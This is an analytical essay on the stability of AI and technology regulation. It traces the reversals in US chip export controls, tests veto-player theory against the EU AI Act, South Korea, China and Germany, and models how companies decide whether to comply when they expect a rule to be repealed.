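Five days before Biden left office, BIS published his last and broadest major change to the controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for buyers in 18 allied and partner countries and limits on the quantities most others could buy. It also added the first controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, according to STR Trade's *Tougher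 Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

On May 13, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and US allies had protested against it. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one, and the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, throughout.

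Leaving the Diffusion Rule in the regulations put an older safeguard in doubt. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new section, and BIS had now said that it would not enforce that section's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied.

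### Trump's rules

Trump at first kept tightening the controls. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a run of new restrictions that started in Biden's final weeks and continued into Trump's first ones. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The H20 is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running models that are already trained.

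The government imposed this requirement in letters to the companies rather than in a published rule, so the public learned of it from Nvidia's report to investors. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the chips' sales in China. This was legally odd, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a license application.

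The next reversal took six weeks. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the entity list to companies at least half owned by those already on it, which stopped a listed company from buying through a subsidiary. BIS suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, according to the Federal Register. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China put off new limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

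On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had treated nine months earlier as too dangerous to sell freely.

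The January rule allowed exports of a chip to China only up to half the number shipped to American customers, and only if they did not delay any American order. Buyers had to screen the people who would use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. The government also wanted 25% of the sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. Since the chips have to enter the country for testing, the tariff is probably how the government collects its share.

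The country rules also changed. In February, BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from the group of countries under US arms embargoes, which also includes China, because the State Department had lifted its embargo on Cambodia.

BIS tightened the policy again in November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10, 2027, but ten days later BIS closed a bigger gap. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centers to rent chips they could not have imported. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know that a data center will provide customers based in embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The limit applies to linked data centers as well as single ones, but exempts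 the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. None of the five was among the 18 countries that Biden had favored, so the rule restores part of the Diffusion Rule while formally repealing it. It does not restore the control on model weights.

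Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) links the rule's timing to a scandal at Nvidia involving Jensen Huang, who had led the company, and a businesswoman. Her firm, Megaspeed, had reportedly bought $12 billion of Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as a sign of the scandal's influence but also called it long-awaited. The scandal may therefore explain the rule's timing better than its contents.

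### What lasted and what moved

The 2018 Act, the licensing office and the entity list have all outlasted two changes of president, and so has the general direction of policy. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". But the performance thresholds and the countries covered have changed, and the charge for permission to export has risen from nothing to 15% and then 25%.

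The Act helps explain both the stability of the controls and the changes to them. It exempts export rules from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from the usual court review. The H200 rule, for example, took effect the day it was published. The Act therefore protects a president's power to restrict exports without protecting any particular restriction.

BIS still exists, but it is less independent than that suggests. BIS (2026) described the November rule, when announcing it, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The US institute, which is in the same department, had lost influence to the White House in much the same way.

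The record contains four clear reversals.

| Policy | Introduced | Reversed | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025, under Biden | May 2025, under Trump | 4 months |
| License barrier for the H20 | April 2025, under Trump | July 2025, under Trump | 3 months |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025, under Trump | November 2025, under Trump | 6 weeks |
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 | October 2022, under Biden | December 2025, under Trump | 38 months |

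Only the first is clearly a case of a new government dropping its predecessor's policy. The last, the H200 decision, also undid a Biden policy, but Trump had enforced that policy for almost 11 months before changing his mind, so the decision fits better as a within-term reversal. That makes one reversal between administrations and three within Trump's second term, or two of each if the H200 decision is counted the other way.

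The Biden administration tightened the chip controls in 2022, 2023, 2024 and January 2025, and never reversed itself. The 2024 election did not end the controls, but it brought in a president who was more willing than Biden to bargain them away. An objection based only on policies repealed just after an inauguration leaves out this change.

### What the changes did

Buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. In April 2025 *The Information* reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, when many people expected Trump to restrict the chip. Some of that demand would have existed anyway, because DeepSeek's success in January had made Chinese companies more eager to run large models.

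Because of the sudden requirement, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. It recovered very little of this after the July reversal. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October.

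The H200 had a similar reception. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculated that the January rule would let China buy about 900,000 chips of that class, twice as many AI chips as its own factories could make in 2026. But Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks already thought China was rejecting the chip. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned $2.4 billion a quarter in China from weaker chips.

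China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2025, so America's changes of mind did not start its turn to domestic chips. Losing access to a product overnight, and then regaining it for a fee, gave China good reason to find another supplier, but a steady ban would have given it at least as strong a reason. The reversals probably did more to make the later US offers worthless, because by then Beijing preferred to protect its own producers.

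Smuggling has weakened the controls whichever rule was in force. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, close to the number that the H200 rule would have allowed. A smuggling case that prosecutors unsealed on the day Trump announced the H200 sales involved $160 million of chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, which is only a few thousand chips at typical prices. The SemiAnalysis figure is one firm's estimate, but Huang told senators in December that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China.

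The newest rule has also had quick effects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or canceled in the rule's first two weeks. The firm expects Chinese developers to train models in China and use foreign data centers mainly to run them.

### Flexibility or lost credibility?

Defenders of the changes think export controls should adapt to circumstances. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that they should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology (BIS, 2026). Once better chips are on sale, denying China an older one does less to preserve America's lead, while selling it brings in money and keeps Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. Washington can also trade the easing of a restriction for something it wants from China. Suspending the Affiliates Rule helped secure rare earths,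 which Washington might not have obtained if it had been unable to change its controls.

Critics answer that a government that lifts a safeguard for money will struggle to persuade anyone that it was a safeguard. They say that taking 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in August did not remove any threat the chip posed to national security in April. The United States also asks allies to give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and they have less reason to agree if Washington may trade away its own restrictions. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026.

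The disagreement depends on what the controls are for. A restriction is useful in trade policy because the government is willing to lift it in exchange for concessions, but that willingness makes it a weaker safeguard. The Affiliates Rule is the best evidence for flexibility, since the United States got something valuable in return. The chip sales are poor evidence for it, because China mostly declined to use the concessions the United States made. China's refusal also limited the harm, but a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on the other side turning down the offer.

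### Writing the controls into law

Some members of Congress want to take part of this choice away from the president. They usually try to do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, which Congress has passed for more than half a century. The 2018 export law was enacted as part of one of these bills.

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, put the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators took it out in December. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security made protection of American orders a condition of H200 sales to China, so the administration accepted a version of the idea as a rule that it could later change.

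Banks tried again in 2026, and in July he got his new bill into the Senate version of the defense package, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Supporters were moving three chip measures into the package, including his. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) called this a new escalation in the rivalry with China. By mid-October Congress had two defense bills to reconcile, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were meanwhile asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

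The Nvidia scandal strengthened the other side. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson, who had been content to let AI companies police themselves, describing a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed to include them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills:

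- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips that leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

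Congress had not passed the three-bill package by December 4. The package would make the controls harder to loosen, but the president would still decide whether to allow H200 sales, subject to the 30-day review. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress could block a license only by passing a law, which Trump could veto. The ban on Blackwell chips would constrain him more, but if he signed it this month and Congress did not extend it, it could expire in June 2028, five months before the next presidential election.

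## Do some political systems keep technology rules longer than others?

Trump could change the rules on chip sales to China several times in a year because nobody else had to agree. Rules should last longer where several parties or chambers must consent to a change. Political scientists have developed this idea into a theory, which can be tested against technology rules in the European Union, South Korea, China and Germany.

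### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The United States has three for ordinary laws: the House, the Senate and the president. A British government with a parliamentary majority is a single veto player, while each governing party in a coalition is usually a separate one. Tsebelis predicts that policy will be more stable when there are more veto players and when their preferences differ more.

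Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a country's AI rules are, where 0 means no rules and 10 means compulsory licensing of every model. Three parties govern together, and each can block a change. They prefer positions 3, 5 and 8, and each wants the rule as close to its own position as possible. If the current rule is at *s*, a party that prefers *a* will accept anything between *s* and 2*a* − *s*, which is the same distance from *a* on the other side.

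With the current rule at 6, the party at 3 would accept anything from 0 to 6, the party at 5 anything from 4 to 6, and the party at 8 anything from 6 to 10. Only 6 is acceptable to all three, so the rule stays at 6. Any rule between 3 and 8 is stuck for the same reason. A rule at 1 could change, because all three parties would accept a stricter one, up to 5. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that everyone would accept the "winset", and treats a small winset as a sign of stability.

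If an election replaced the party at 8 with a party at 4, all three parties would accept anything from 4 to 6, so they could loosen the rule. If the election instead replaced the party at 5 with one at 7, the rule would stay at 6, because the parties at 3 and 8 already block every change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls a player in the middle "absorbed" because its veto adds nothing. Under single-party government, by contrast, the rule could move from 8 to 3 as soon as a party at 3 defeated a party at 8.

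The same arithmetic also makes rules hard to adopt in the first place. Starting from no rule, at 0, a party at 8 governing alone could go straight to 8. The three-party coalition could go no further than 6, because the party at 3 would prefer no rule to anything stricter than 6. If that party wanted no rule at all, it would block every proposal.

Veto players also do little to protect a rule when their preferences all shift in the same direction. If fear of falling behind foreign rivals moved the three parties' preferred positions from 3, 5 and 8 to 1, 3 and 5, they could agree to cut the rule from 6 to 4. A serious accident could move them toward stricter rules.

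A country where many political actors can veto changes to its safeguards might therefore struggle to update them. *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* disputes this, arguing that veto holders who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and so keep policy both stable and adaptable. It offers some cross-national evidence, but the argument depends on politicians expecting to deal with each other again on reasonably good terms.

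### What the statistics show

Tsebelis tested the theory himself in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using 75 important labor laws from 15 Western European countries. Governments passed fewer of these laws when their parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they differed more from the previous government.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) was a much larger test and found weaker support for the theory. It counted about 5,600 social, labor, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, the policy distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in coalitions that needed every member party for a majority, the most divided governments passed about 32% fewer reforms a year than the least divided. Governments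 far from their predecessors' positions passed about 25% more than those close to them.

These figures count reforms of every kind, including new protections, so they don't directly measure how long a rule lasts. Angelova and colleagues also mainly compare governments within the same country. That removes a lot of misleading variation, but we can't use their results to judge whether Germany, say, is steadier than Britain.

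In *Measuring and Explaining Regulatory Reform in the EU*, Citi and Justesen (2013) coded 169 EU laws on energy, telecommunications, post and transport from 1984 to 2012. They calculated the share of possible coalitions of national governments that had enough votes to pass a law under the rules of the time. Each additional percentage point in this share was associated with about 16% more regulatory changes a year. The left-right positions of the EU institutions had no significant effect, which suggests that voting rules mattered more than who had won elections.

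Other results in the same study fit the theory badly. Ideological distance between the institutions made no difference, and each new member state was associated with about 8% more changes, although the theory predicts that more governments make agreement harder. Citi and Justesen suggest that new members brought new demands, which governments settled by trading votes. With only 29 yearly observations, the study can't separate the effects of many causes. *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, which applied the theory to telecommunications in rich countries, concluded that the theory's simplicity is both its great advantage and its weakness.

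### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is hard to change. The European Commission has to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, both have to accept it. The Council normally needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The Act was also slow to pass, as the theory predicts. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the French and German campaign against binding rules for general-purpose models weakened those rules.

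The Act's duties start in stages. Those on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices, were due to begin one or two years later, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, a delay of 12 months.

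Postponing the duties took far less time than creating them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the change on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a disagreement over product rules held up a deal expected in late April, but postponing the duties had wide support. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45 and approved the final text in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

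Tsebelis stresses the importance of what happens if nobody agrees. Under the EU's AI Act, the high-risk duties would have started automatically, so deadlock would have favored the safeguard. The sunset clauses in the draft Great American AI Act would have made deadlock work against safeguards. The EU's design was better, but it didn't prevent the delay, because the Commission, Parliament and most governments all wanted one.

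The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply and the national bodies meant to oversee compliance were late. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* also reports that both institutions wanted to postpone the duties until the standards were ready.

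The Act also faced political pressure. Kraus notes that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the first half of 2025 and that the Trump administration lobbied against carrying out the Act. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. It cites reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million. The late standards were a real problem for companies, but opponents of the Act could also use them as a respectable argument for delay.

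The Omnibus kept the Act's most important rules for frontier AI, the duties on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

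Some parts of the Act became stronger. The Commission's AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. The Omnibus also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the Act's transparency duties still applied from August 2, 2026.

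A guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* is almost right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus requires them only to support their staff's learning. It also permanently removes some products from the high-risk category by narrowing the definition of a "safety component".

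Europeans elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, after the old one had approved the Act and before the Commission proposed the delay. This probably made the delay easier to pass. But Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed postponing part of it, so the election at most partly explains the delay.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and in June voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party. The Act took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. It requires developers to identify and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

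The Act survived even though South Korea had only one veto player from June 2025, by Tsebelis's method of counting. Lee's Democratic Party held both the presidency and the Assembly and could easily have repealed the Act, but the party had voted for it and had no reason to undo it.

Lee's government did soften the Act by announcing a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would do little to deter a frontier developer even without the grace period. But the grace period shows that a ministry can suspend enforcement without asking the legislature. Kraus mentions that some commentators already considered the law much friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

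### China's turns without elections

If elections were the main cause of unstable policy, China's policy should be unusually stable. Its specific AI rules have been fairly stable. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes and chatbots in 2023 and on labeling AI-generated content in 2025, each adding to the earlier ones. China can also act quickly. Its chatbot rules took effect four months after the first draft, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years.

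The chatbot rules also changed a lot in those four months. The April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version required them only to take effective steps to improve the data, and exempted models not offered to the public. A general AI law has made less progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

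China's policy toward technology companies in general swung much further. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week. As the economy weakened in 2022, China's leaders began promising to support the big internet companies, and by mid-2023 the premier was courting them.

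Xi Jinping was in charge throughout the policy turns from 2020 to 2023. Tsebelis predicts that where one person decides, policy changes when that person's preferences change or a successor brings new ones. Chinese policymaking is messier than that, since ministries bargain with each other and can stall a law. Still, these turns show that a government that doesn't face voters can be erratic.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

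AI laws are too new to show how a rule fares over decades, but Germany's decision to give up nuclear power can be traced over 23 years.

| Date | Decision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Agreement with power companies to close plants after about 32 years of operation, written into law in 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens |
| Autumn 2010 | Plants' lives extended by an average of 12 years | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats |
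| June 2011 | Eight plants closed for good, and the rest to close by the end of 2022 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats |
| April 2023 | Last three plants closed, after a delay of three and a half months | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats |

The extension in 2010 fits the theory well. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats had opposed the phase-out, but when they came to power in 2005 they had to govern with the Social Democrats, who could block any change. The phase-out therefore survived a change of chancellor. In 2009 an election replaced the Social Democrats with the Free Democrats, who also wanted to keep the plants open, and a year later the new coalition extended the plants' lives. It lacked a majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, so it argued that the law didn't need that chamber's consent. Several states challenged this in court.

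The reversal in 2011 had a different cause. In March an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and within days Merkel suspended the extension. By the end of June the Bundestag, the main chamber, had voted 513 to 79 to close every German plant. The same chancellor and coalition undid their own law in about eight months, with no national election in between. Fear of voters may have played a part, since an important state election was less than two weeks away when Merkel suspended the extension.

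Germany closed its last nuclear plant near the date the original agreement had implied. But because of the reversals, the government agreed in 2021 to pay power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Elections or veto players?

| Case | Who had to agree | Election beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Commission, Parliament and Council | Yes, for Parliament | Postponed |
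| EU duties on general-purpose models | Commission, Parliament and Council | Yes, for Parliament | Kept |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President and Assembly, both controlled by one party | Yes | Kept, with fines suspended |
| China's crackdown on technology companies | Party leadership | No | Reversed |
| Germany's phase-out, 2010 | Two allied parties | Yes | Reversed |
| Germany's extension, 2011 | The same two parties | No | Reversed |

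Elections explain these outcomes poorly. Only the German decision of 2010 is a clear case of voters replacing a government and the new one undoing a rule. South Korea kept its law after a change of president, and China reversed its policy without an election.

The number of veto players explains the differences somewhat better. It helps explain why the EU took years to pass its AI Act while China issued chatbot rules in months, and why Germany's nuclear phase-out survived Merkel's first term but not the start of her second. It doesn't explain South Korea, where the new government could have repealed the law but didn't want to. Having few veto players doesn't guarantee quick action either, since Britain hasn't passed the AI law its government promised.

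Neither explanation accounts for how often everyone with a veto moved in the same direction, as they did in Germany after Fukushima and in the EU because of delayed standards and economic worries. Requiring more people to agree is a good defense against one hostile party winning an election but a poor one against a recession, a trade threat or a general fear of losing a technological race, and frontier AI is exposed to all of these.

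The number of veto players also varies within a country. Changing an American statute requires the agreement of three, while changing an executive order requires only one. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to make policy when lawmakers are deadlocked. On AI, presidents have done much of this through executive orders and export rules. The vetoes that make American statutes durable have therefore helped push AI policy into forms that are easier to reverse.

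## How do companies behave when they expect a rule to be reversed?

A rule can lose much of its effect before anyone repeals it. Companies that expect the next government to drop a rule have less reason to spend money on obeying it now, for example by hiring testers or redesigning a product. If many companies think this way, the prospect of an election weakens even the rules that the next government keeps.

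### When obeying a rule pays

Take a company that cares only about money. Let C be the cost of complying with a rule, F the fine for breaking it, d the chance that regulators catch and punish a violation, and s the chance that the rule survives long enough for them to do so. The company complies if

s × d × F > C.

Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is $50 million, the chance of punishment is 50% and compliance costs $10 million. If the rule were certain to survive, breaking it would cost the company $25 million on average. The company therefore complies only if it thinks the rule's chance of surviving is above 40% (10/25). If it puts that chance at 30%, the expected fine is $7.5 million, and breaking the rule is cheaper.

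A government can make up for doubts about a rule's future by raising the fine. If the rule has an even chance of surviving, doubling the fine has the same effect as making survival certain. But a larger fine also gives companies more reason to lobby for repeal, which lowers s. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 is too small to justify the cost of serious safety testing, even if s and d are both 1.

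Companies also have reasons to comply that don't depend on the rule. Customers may insist on tested products, and a developer that skipped its tests will have a harder time in court after an accident. If these benefits are worth R, the company complies when s × d × F + R > C. With R at $4 million, the company in the example complies whenever s is above 0.24. With R above $10 million, it complies even if it is sure the rule will disappear. Other governments' rules have a similar effect, since a developer that must still run a test for the EU saves little when the United States drops the same requirement.

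### The value of waiting

A company can often wait to see what happens to a rule before complying, but the formula leaves out this option and treats compliance as a choice between now and never. Waiting is valuable when the company can't recover the money it spent on compliance after a repeal. The standard account of the value of waiting is *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

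Suppose next year's election will settle the rule's fate, and complying after the election would still cost $10 million. A company that waits pays that sum only if the rule survives, so on average it pays 10s. It also pays w, the cost of running late, such as a small early fine or the expense of rushed work. Ignoring interest, it should comply now only if

10 < 10s + w, or s > 1 − w/10.

With w at $2 million, s has to be above 0.8, twice the earlier threshold. A company that thinks the rule has a 70% chance of surviving will therefore wait, even though it intends to obey if the rule stays in force. If it could recover half of the $10 million after a repeal, for example by moving the testers to other work, the threshold would fall to 0.6.

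Waiting is lawful if the duty hasn't started, unlike breaking the rule. It also differs from lobbying, in which a company openly tries to change the rule. Lawmakers often give companies a long lead time to prepare, but companies can also use it to wait for an election. With the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, for example, developers might learn who had won the next presidential election before most of their duties began.

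### Evidence from power plants

Policy uncertainty and investment tend to move in opposite directions. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from how often newspapers wrote about uncertain economic policy. They then compared companies by how much they depended on the government, measured by the share of revenue that came from government purchases (*Higher policy uncertainty curbs business investment and employment growth*). When uncertainty rose, the more dependent companies cut investment and hiring more.

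The Cato Institute's short version of *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* reports that a rise in policy uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 foreshadows a fall of about 6% in gross investment and 0.35% in employment across the US economy. It describes these results as "not necessarily causal", since a weak economy can also make policy uncertain. The results also cover investment in general, and a company that invests less in factories may still obey safety rules.

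Studies of pollution rules address this question more directly. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) examines a 2005 federal rule that required coal plants in the eastern United States to cut sulfur dioxide emissions from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule shouldn't cover them, so until the court ruled in December 2008, plants in those states had more reason than the others to doubt they would have to comply. Dorsey compared how emissions changed after 2005 at plants in those three states and at the other plants.

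Plants in states where the rule was more in doubt installed fewer scrubbers, expensive machines that remove sulfur from smoke. Their owners tended to buy cleaner coal or emissions permits instead, which they could stop buying if the states won. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that these plants reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that the delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance. Many of them installed scrubbers after the court upheld the rule. Dorsey got similar results when he looked only at companies with plants in both groups of states, so differences in managers' attitudes probably don't explain the results.

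But uncertainty can also reduce pollution. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2023) studied a 2012 federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal plants. Some states already had settled mercury standards. The study compared how often plants closed in those states and elsewhere to estimate how likely owners thought federal enforcement was. The estimate fell from 100% in 2012 to 43% in 2014, during the court challenges, and rose to 99.9% in 2015.

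Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculate that if the government had settled the question in 2012, the plants' profits would have been $1.39 billion higher, but pollution would have done an extra $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion of damage. Many plants were barely profitable, and their owners closed them rather than bet that the rule would fail. Some of those owners would have kept their plants running if they had known in advance that there would be no rule.

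The study's introduction illustrates the logic with an oil company that must decide whether to drill before it learns if a new policy will raise the price of oil from $50 to $70 a barrel. The chance is one half, so the company acts on the average price, $60. It will always drill if drilling costs $55 a barrel and never if it costs $65. If it knew the outcome in advance, it would drill in either case only when the price rose to $70, which is half the time.

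The mercury study also found that early certainty about the rule would have reduced pollution if plants had been unlikely to close. That case is closer to frontier AI, because a large developer won't leave the business over a testing rule. The comparison is weaker on cost, because a scrubber is useless without a rule that requires it, while testers and computers have other uses. Developers therefore have less to gain by waiting.

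Both studies mainly concern doubts raised by lawsuits. Dorsey cites research by Kira Fabrizio that deals more closely with political reversal. Fabrizio found that state mandates for renewable energy increased investment on average, but by significantly less in states that had reversed such policies before. Companies apparently take a government's past reversals into account, and the US government already has a considerable record of them on AI.

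### TikTok and the $850 billion fine

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business by January 19, 2025. If it didn't, American companies could no longer distribute or host the app, and those that did would face fines of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

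ByteDance didn't sell in time. On January 20 Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept extending the pause for about a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the US business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

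TikTok's hosting companies brought the app back within a day of shutting it down, relying on Trump's promise of an executive order. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until mid-February, when the attorney general assured them in writing that the government would not pursue them. A later administration might still try to collect a fine, because the government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $850 billion is an expected cost of $850 million, which makes Apple and Google's caution easy to understand.

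After they received the letters, Apple and Google distributed an app that an act of Congress prohibited them from distributing. This is the clearest case of companies openly acting against a statute because they expected no punishment. But the president had invited them to do it, so it is poor evidence that companies defy rules on their own initiative.

### A fine that changed for nine years

US fuel economy standards set an average miles per gallon (mpg) for each carmaker's new vehicles. A carmaker that falls short owes a penalty for each tenth of an mpg it misses by, multiplied by the number of vehicles. Missing the standard by 2 mpg on a million vehicles costs $110 million at a rate of $5.50 per tenth, or $280 million at $14. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) traces the rate's history.

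| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Obama's regulators raise the rate from $5.50 to $14, and later agree to start with 2019 models |
| July 2017 | Trump's regulators postpone the increase |
| April 2018 | A court cancels the postponement |
| July 2019 | Trump's regulators keep the rate at $5.50 |
| August 2020 | A court cancels that decision too |
| January 2021 | Six days before Trump leaves office, his regulators put off the increase until 2022 models |
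| April 2022 | Biden's regulators restore the increase for 2019 models onward |
| July 2025 | Congress sets the penalty at zero |

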